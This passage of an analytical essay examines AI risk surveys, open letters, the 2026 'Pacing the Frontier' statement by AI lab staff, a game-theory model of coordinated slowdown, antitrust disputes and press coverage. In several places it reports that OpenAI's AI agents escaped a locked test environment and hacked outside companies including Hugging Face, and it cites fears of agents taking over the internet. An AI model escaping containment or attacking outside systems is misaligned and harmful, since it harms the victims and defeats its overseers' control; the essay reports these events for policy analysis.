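| Question | How probable it is that future AI will lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Agree or disagree: "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
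| Result | Median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent | 77 percent agreed | 3 percent named existential risk |

A researcher could easily give all three answers, even though people can cite the first two results to show that researchers fear extinction and the third to show that they don't. She might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, think that her colleagues should be concerned about it, and still worry most about jobs because she expects job losses to come sooner. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 percent as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks, but their question measures what people worry about most, not whether they take other risks seriously. They also put worries about alignment and control in a separate category, which accounts for another 4 percent. The largest category, malicious use, had only 11 percent, so no single worry dominated.

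Their stronger criticism is that Grace treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, asked them for a probability, and gave them no chance to describe the risk in their own way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing too. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A minority who gave very high probabilities pulled the mean to three times the median, so the difference between the two matters as well.

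While 77 percent of Field's respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It is sensible to hold both views, but a petition can't record them because people can only sign it or not. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, a survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues also found mixed views, classing 41 percent of the scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public.

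### What non-response does to a survey

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3 percent of the people they invited. If the people who ignore a survey think differently from those who answer it, the results will be biased, and a larger sample won't correct that.

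We can conclude very little from Field's result without making assumptions about the people who did not answer. If 10 percent answered and 77 percent of those agreed, the share of invitees who agreed could be anywhere from about 8 percent, if none of the others agreed, to about 98 percent, if all of them did.

That range is too pessimistic, however, because people who agree and people who disagree probably don't respond at wildly different rates. Let *s* be the share of respondents who agree, and suppose that people who agree are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't. The share among everyone invited is then

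*s* / (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

If people who thought researchers should be concerned were twice as likely as others to answer Field's survey, the true share who thought so would be 0.77 / (0.77 + 2 × 0.23), or about 63 percent. It would fall below half only if they were more than three times as likely to answer. If researchers who worry most about extinction were half as likely as others to answer O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the 3 percent would rise to about 6. Both findings would therefore hold under a fair amount of response bias. Nobody can make such a correction for an open letter, because a list of signers doesn't record the people who disagree.

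The direction of the bias is harder to determine. Field thought that people already interested in AI safety might have been more likely to respond to him, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship in which he took part. They made up only 9 percent of the sample, though, so leaving them out would lower the 77 percent figure to 75 at the lowest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests instead that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

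Self-selection can be very strong among people who attend an event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's mean estimate before a Harvard event was 50.5 percent on a question adapted from Grace's, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. But people who sign an open letter also select themselves, so they are more like that audience than like a random sample of researchers.

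Survey results also go out of date. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which Grace's respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Opinions about extinction may also have changed since then, yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' views. The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoids this problem by surveying a standing panel of experts repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring 2026 round, the median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. Forecasters with strong track records expected this by 2028. The questions in that round were about when AI will gain such abilities, though, and experts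 could change those dates without changing how dangerous they think AI is.

In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). This is closer to the pause letter's demand than any result in the three earlier surveys. Uneven response rates could also overturn a narrow majority more easily than the one Field found. If the figure were 55 percent, supporters of a slowdown would need to be only 1.2 times as likely to respond as others for the true share to be half.

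### From experts to coalitions

Some organisers have stopped relying mainly on experts. Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, signed the 2025 Superintelligence Statement alongside Hinton and Bengio. Bannon and Rice also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026.

Coalition members wrote the declaration at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). The institute counts 33 principles in it, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) puts the number at 34. The coalition opposes legal personhood for AI. It wants labels that show whether people are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives over some of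 the worst harms.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the coalition's website, shows the logos of 42 organisations. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Some are AI campaign groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI, and the Future of Life Institute itself is also listed. Common Cause, which campaigns on democracy, appears twice, for its national organisation and its California branch.

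Even if each added claim drives away some signers, the coalition probably managed to agree on 33 principles because its members could bargain over the text, which nearly all signers of the pause letter could not. A parents' group may care most about chatbots that form attachments with children, and a union about companies replacing workers. Each can accept principles it cares less about in return for the ones it wants. The result is closer to a party platform than to a scientific finding, and an endorsement reveals little about which principles the endorser would insist on.

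A coalition also has a different kind of authority. The American Federation of Teachers has members who vote, so a legislator has good reason to care what it wants. But the union has no special knowledge of whether developers can control a superintelligent system, and its endorsement is not evidence that they can't. Breadth also helps, because a Republican who fears looking like a follower of Bengio can point to Bannon, and a Democrat can point to the unions. In Haas's terms, this is a coalition of interest groups. Its members share few beliefs about what causes the danger, but it may well influence a legislature more easily than a group of experts who do share such beliefs.

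The list can mislead even about whom the signers represent. Union leaders can endorse a text without balloting their members. Hardin names Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals among the individual endorsers. The association itself is not one of the 42 organisations, but a hasty reader could count its churches as supporters. The institute had also launched a related advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, so the declaration's total of a million or more signatures may partly reflect how many people heard about it.

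The institute's own poll is better evidence of what voters think than the million signatures, because it also counted voters who disagreed. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. 83 percent agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", though it is hard to imagine many people choosing the opposite.

Experts still appear on these lists. Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the declaration. In July 2026, Nobel laureates met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, for an assembly that ended with the signing of a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the meeting, which the Vatican hosted, as an outgrowth of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. A Nobel Prize in chemistry or medicine doesn't make anyone an expert on AI,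 so many of the laureates probably contributed prestige more than knowledge.

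## When AI companies' staff and leaders sign

People who work at AI companies know far more about advanced AI than a chemistry laureate does, but they also stand to gain or lose far more money from what governments do about it. Both facts affect how much weight to give the statement that more than 1,200 of them signed in the summer of 2026.

### The statement and its signers

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI could make the future much better, but that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, it warns, their capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Companies and governments may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at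 once. The signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers don't ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day the statement appeared, though some headline writers missed this. The site opened on 28 July with 1,134 signers and showed 1,171 the next day. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman).

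Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and that Google had not immediately responded. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". It had similarly placed the need for independent review "at some point", in the sentence that the pause letter quoted against it in 2023.

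Nearly all the first signers worked for four American companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) used a copy of the list made on launch day and counted 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which leaves 18 from everywhere else. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing. He also reprinted Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some Google signers work elsewhere in the company.

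Mowshowitz thinks the drafters got as many important signatories as they could for a statement this strong. The drafters asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not mention extinction. Dean Ball, who had objected to the Superintelligence Statement, was working at OpenAI by then and signed this one. He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be "negligent".

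Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the drafters were "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could offer. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems that break out of test environments, while many signers meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was the right choice.

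### The signers' reasons

Seventy of the first signers added public comments. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that they disagree with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to slow AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis.

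They also disagreed about policy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his employer was making a catastrophe more likely. Still, most of these signers seem to accept the request they signed, unlike some signers of the pause letter. Their request is much easier to accept than the pause letter's because someone who opposes a slowdown today can still want the tools for one.

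Schulman signed for a different kind of reason, that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety had also wanted common knowledge, so that researchers would feel free to speak. It also matters between competing companies because each one's pace depends on what it thinks the others believe. Suppose researchers at Google and OpenAI all privately want a slowdown. Those at Google have heard this about OpenAI from friends, but they can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI has heard the same about Google. They may then expect OpenAI to race out of fear of Google, and race themselves. A public list of names solves this because everyone can read it and see that everyone else can too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that once people in China, the US and the various companies all see that the others want to slow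 down, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

### A two-company example

Whether Klingner is right depends on what each company would gain by breaking a joint slowdown. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
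| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint slowdown (4 each) to a race (2 each), but neither will slow down alone, because it would get 0. A company that races alone wins the market but also faces the risks of hurrying, so it gets only 3.

A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B will slow, slowing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to A and racing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so A races. If A sees that B's chief scientist and several hundred of its staff have signed the statement, and raises its estimate to 80 percent, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Slowing becomes the better choice once A's estimate passes two thirds. In this case the signatures could end the race without changing anyone's preferences.

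Now suppose a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. A then does better by racing whether B slows (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge does not solve it, because each company can know that the other prefers a joint slowdown to a race but would still break an agreement to slow down.

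Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement alone can't show whether the lone racer's payoff is nearer 3 or 5, because that depends on how bad each company thinks winning a reckless race would be. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", would presumably put it lower than 3. An executive who expects the winner to dominate the world economy might put it at 5 or more.

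In the harder case, the companies need a way to catch and punish cheating. Suppose a company that breaks a joint slowdown loses 2 if inspectors catch it. If inspectors always catch it, its payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the companies are back in the situation shown in the first table. If inspectors catch it with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 5 − 2*q*, and *q* must be more than one half for this to be less than the 4 it would get by slowing down. This is why the signers ask for technical tools as well as diplomacy.

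Public signatures may create a small penalty for racing, because a company that races after its leaders have signed could lose the trust of its staff. But most signers can't decide how fast their companies move, and the statement doesn't commit even those who can. Two companies that slowed down would also benefit less if a third kept racing, and neither SpaceX nor the Chinese companies had signaled a willingness to slow down.

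### Insiders' knowledge and interests

Insiders' warnings deserve extra weight if the insiders know things outsiders don't and lose something by speaking. Signers see unreleased models and know how much research AI already does. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". But the statement includes no unpublished evidence, so readers have to trust the signers.

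The companies' own disclosures are better evidence than signed statements, because someone who distrusts every signer can still draw conclusions from the events disclosed. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

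It is harder to show that the signers were speaking against their own interest. In the example, a joint slowdown is the best outcome for both companies. Amodei later wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that asks for such a slowdown may be right about the danger, but it isn't asking for something that would hurt its business.

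Some ordinary employees probably feared that signing would hurt them, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous on the public list. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had their companies' endorsement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Those at Google and Meta signed without such public support, so their signatures are probably better evidence of conviction. Anthropic's large share of the list may partly reflect whom it hires, since many people join the company because they already worry about AI.

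### The regulatory capture objection

Critics think AI companies gain from warning that their products could escape human control, because such warnings advertise how powerful the products are and invite regulations that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The second gain would be a form of *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with annual sales of $10 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $50 million.

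*Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf (2026) made a more careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down together and keeps their places. At least one signer, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, shared the worry. He described his signature as a "conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture.

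According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed duties only for developers above certain thresholds, initially based on computing power. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Small companies would be exempt, so the arithmetic above overstates the harm to them. The rules could still deter the companies Anthropic has most reason to fear, which are medium-sized ones about to cross the threshold.

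The venture capitalist David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but airlines and drug makers can thrive under rules that also keep new competitors out. A better reply is that a company's motives don't settle whether its warning is true. Geoffrey Hinton, who had no AI company to protect, left Google to give a similar warning.

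### Lobbying, bills and conduct

We would expect the July statement from both frightened and cynical insiders, so it can't settle the argument about motives, but other evidence could. A company that believed its own warnings would support rules that hurt its own business, ask for the same things in private as in public, and sometimes slow down without being forced to. If it mainly wanted an advantage, it would seek protection from liability and competitors and keep building as before. Executives can be sincerely afraid and still prefer rules that suit them, so the record is likely to be mixed.

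The lobbying evidence justifies some suspicion. In September Amodei publicly asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, which bars competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about "a broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. "Broad" may be only the reporter's word, but if Anthropic did ask officials for much more than Amodei requested publicly, that would support the critics.

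Amodei's positions on legislation are better evidence of his sincerity. In June he called for mandatory testing of advanced systems for several dangers, including loss of control, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) correctly predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November passage in which Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted protection from state laws and lawsuits would ask for the opposite. He also backed three bills as ways to restrain China, but this is poor evidence of sincerity because Chinese companies are Anthropic's competitors. An essay is also easy to publish, so a better test would be what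 the company's lobbyists accept when legislators write the text of a bill.

OpenAI's conduct is hard to interpret. It paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face attack, but most companies would do something after an incident like that. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. At about the same time, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The release broke no promise in the July statement, and a company would do the same whether it feared being overtaken or meant its warnings only as advertising.

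### The antitrust lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet.

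Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei considered that step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so in the example it would raise *q*. He acknowledged that parts of the second step would be "legally challenging".

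Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that a slower race would give subscribers less for their money. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

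According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that the coordination began months earlier, and quote its line about "intense competitive pressure". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The July signers only made a request of this kind to the government, so the statement seems a weak part of the case. The exchange in September is closer to what antitrust law forbids.

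The two-company example poses a difficulty for anyone who wants companies to coordinate, because it would also describe a price cartel if we replaced "slow" with "charge high prices" and "race" with "undercut". Both companies prefer high prices to a price war, but neither will raise prices alone. Antitrust law exists to stop them from reaching the outcome they both prefer, because it would hurt their customers, whom the table leaves out. With AI, the table also leaves out everyone who would suffer in a catastrophe, and they would gain from a slowdown. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, spoke for these people too, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. He agrees with the signers about the danger but wants a different remedy.

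Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, the law is a weaker excuse for not cooperating, at least for work such as sharing safety research. An agreement on how fast to develop products would be much riskier.

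### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic then slowed one part of its work on its own, which the July signers had said competition discourages. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

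Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which it considered a slight underestimate. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research.

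The group rated another measure more highly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimated that if the company kept this up for as long as AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but it makes sense that a repeated short wait would matter more than a single long one.

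Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, since a six-week delay could be a large sacrifice for Anthropic in a close race, as he judged it, and still do little for the world, as they did, because it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. So the delay is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings than that the public is safer. It also suggests that the two-company example is too stark, because a company with a lead can slow down a little without losing everything.

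Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal gap in the schedule. The embedded evaluators could probably settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training plans from before November and publish what they found.

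## How the press reports statements and counterstatements

Most voters and ministers probably never read the original text of an expert statement. They see a headline and a paragraph or two, so a reporter's summary can matter more than the organisers' wording. The staff statement of July 2026 is a good case to study because its request is a single sentence, and outlets from Orlando to Bangkok reported it within a day or so.

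### What makes a statement news

A signed statement saves a reporter work because it comes with famous names, a signature count, a sentence to quote and a launch date. The reporter also doesn't have to judge whether the warning is true, because they can report who signed it.

After quoting the July signers' request, Stan wrote that "the names are the story" and listed executives and chief scientists. Fortune's 2023 headline about the pause letter named Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, gave the number of signatures and used the word "ban". Neither man was an AI researcher, and the headline did not mention Yoshua Bengio, who was. An October 2026 headline did name him. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) reported on a letter about AI systems that break out of test environments. The article mentions David Lie,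 a Toronto professor who said "we drafted this letter", only further down. The Canadian outlet also counted nearly 70 Canadian signers, which made a worldwide letter national news.

A rising number of signatures gives outlets a reason to return to a story. Eight days after the July launch, Axios (2026) told Seattle readers that more than 1,200 employees had signed, and quoted remarks Sam Altman had made a week earlier. The local angle was that Microsoft and Amazon are based in the area, though nearly all the first signers worked for four other companies.

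The sentence that organisers want quoted should be short. The 2023 extinction statement was short enough for reporters to print in full. The July organisers set their request apart from the rest of the text, so many reports quote the words "deliberately pace".

Organisers can also give reporters advance access. Under an embargo, several reporters get the text early and promise not to publish before a set hour. The Future of Life Institute arranged an embargo for the pause letter before the text leaked. In an exclusive, one outlet gets the story first, and the organisers hope for more prominent coverage in return. Politicians do this too. When 32 members of the US House of Representatives wrote a letter about software flaws that AI systems had found, Axios' *AI+ Government* described it as "shared first with Axios".

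### From the first report to local stations

Stan credits Bloomberg with breaking the news that the July statement was circulating. The Baton Rouge Business Report, in a one-sentence item, described employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as still "circulating a petition". At 20:45 GMT on 28 July, MLex, whose readers follow regulation, quoted the request verbatim in *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Washenko (2026) followed 35 minutes later with *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. That headline went further than the signers, who had asked for "governance tools" but not for any particular rule.

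Outlets then copied from one another. Stan took the first report from Bloomberg, the companies' endorsements from Reuters, and from NBC News the point that nobody was asking for a slowdown yet. Just after midnight GMT, a Chinese outlet relayed Bloomberg's story in iFeng's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026; "1,100 employees of AI giants jointly demand that the US slow AI development"). The relayed story was already out of date, because it said OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment when both had already endorsed the statement. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), published 44 minutes later, opened with translations of their endorsements.

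Copying can also add information. A Thai agency story on the news site RYT9 (2026) named two nonprofits that supported the project, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Many reports left out these names, which readers need if they want to know who is behind a statement.

CNN's story reached local stations' audiences through its wire service. ABC7 in Los Angeles, ABC7 in Chicago, ABC11 in Raleigh-Durham and ABC13 in Houston all published it in the same second, at 16:05 GMT on 29 July. KQ2 also ran it. The stations kept CNN's headline, about employees "calling for a slowdown in AI development".

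The Orlando station WFTV wrote its own short version 45 minutes later, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). It reported that OpenAI's models had "attempted to hack rival companies". The models had succeeded, and Hugging Face, the best-known victim, is not a rival AI laboratory.

### The headlines and the text

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. A writer who reports this as a call for a slowdown skips two steps, because somebody would first have to build the tools, and somebody would then have to decide that the danger was great enough to use them.

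Some writers were careful about this. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*, described a framework that could slow development "if risks outpace human oversight". Others were careful only in the text below the headline, as in Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The Standard, in Hong Kong, used copy from the news agency AFP for *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, and Dom (2026) used some of the same phrases in *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* for Euronews.

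| Report | Request in the headline | Request in the opening lines |
|---|---|---|
| ABC7 (CNN's story) | "A slowdown in AI development" | The US should "slow the pace" |
| WFTV | The US should "slow pace of A.I. development" | "A more cautious approach" |
| The Standard (AFP's story) | None; a slowdown "may be needed" | Help to "slow down the release" of the most advanced models |
| Dom | Governments should "decelerate" the industry | Steps to "deliberately pace" AI |
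| Notebookcheck | Washington should "slow AI down" | Tools for slowing AI "if necessary" |
| iFeng (translated) | The US should slow AI | A mechanism for controlling the pace when necessary |
| Nolan | Help "building an AI slowdown plan" | Tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary" |
| Hsiao | "Mechanisms to slow frontier AI" | A framework for slowing AI if risks outpace oversight |

Half of these opening lines keep the condition. Notebookcheck and iFeng left it out of their headlines but restored it immediately afterward. Huxiu did much the same. It demanded brakes in its headline, then explained in its summary that the signers wanted to regulate the pace, not pause. That's fine for people who read on, but many people see only the headline. KQ2 mentioned the slowdown in its headline, photo caption and first sentence, and didn't mention the tools until the second sentence.

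Two of the departures are odd. Dom's headline has "decelerate" in quotation marks, though the word is not in the statement, and refers to "governments", though the signers addressed only one. AFP's "release" is a different request, because the signers were worried about training, and a company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one. AFP's mistake may have come from the statement itself, where the signers mention work already underway "to monitor frontier model releases", or from recent news that the US government had blocked the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

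The summary can also change within a single outlet. On 30 July, Axios described a framework "capable of throttling AI development". On 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described tools for slowing development "if AI begins advancing beyond human control". By 5 August, the Seattle edition was describing a petition for "a global effort to slow AI development", without the condition about human control.

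National newsrooms reported the statement fairly accurately on the first day. *More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth* (2026), from the automated news tracker PULSE, lists eight headlines. Five use a form of the word "pace", Reuters's describes an effort to "manage risks", the Baton Rouge outlet's is a question about how fast is too fast, and only CNN's uses "slowdown". But CNN's version was the one that went out to the local stations, so one editor's word choice may have reached more people than several more accurate headlines.

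The word "slowdown" is partly accurate. AI companies don't need an international effort to go faster, so "pace" is partly a euphemism for "slow", and Anthropic told CNN that it wanted "the ability to slow it". Some signers wanted a slowdown soon. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The difference between wanting the ability to slow AI and wanting a slowdown matters to a minister, who could fund research on verification the next day but would have to take on an entire industry to slow it down. It also matters to the signers, because opponents can now attack them for a demand they did not make.

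### The cause that reporters added

Nearly every report tied the July statement to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. Dom wrote that the call came "in response to" it, and a caption on ABC7's Los Angeles page said workers were calling for a slowdown "after extensive OpenAI security incident". The statement does not mention the incident. The reason its signers gave was that AI may soon automate AI research while competition keeps anyone from slowing down.

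The incident probably helped to collect signatures, but the argument is older. According to Nolan, Anthropic published research in June arguing that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace this acceleration. The July text uses almost the same wording.

In Entman's terms, reporters roughly kept the signers' remedy but supplied a more vivid cause. This is understandable, since an actual break-in is easier to report than a possible acceleration. But the two causes call for different remedies. Someone who thinks the problem is models escaping from test environments may be satisfied with stronger ones, which would do nothing about companies racing to automate research.

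The added cause can also end up in official records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news about AI into incidents and hazards. The monitor logged the petition as a hazard in the OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), partly because the coverage discussed a system that had "escaped control". A petition is not itself a hazard, so a researcher who later counts the monitor's entries could mistake publicity about danger for new evidence of danger.

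### What content analyses have measured

To find out whether statements change news coverage as a whole, researchers would need to sort large numbers of articles by topic or frame, a method called content analysis.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, and analysed more than 49,000 sentences with frame semantics, a linguistic method that assumes a word brings to mind a type of situation with set roles. "Warn", for example, involves a speaker, a listener and a danger. These frames are smaller than Entman's, but they let researchers count who speaks in stories about AI and what role AI plays.

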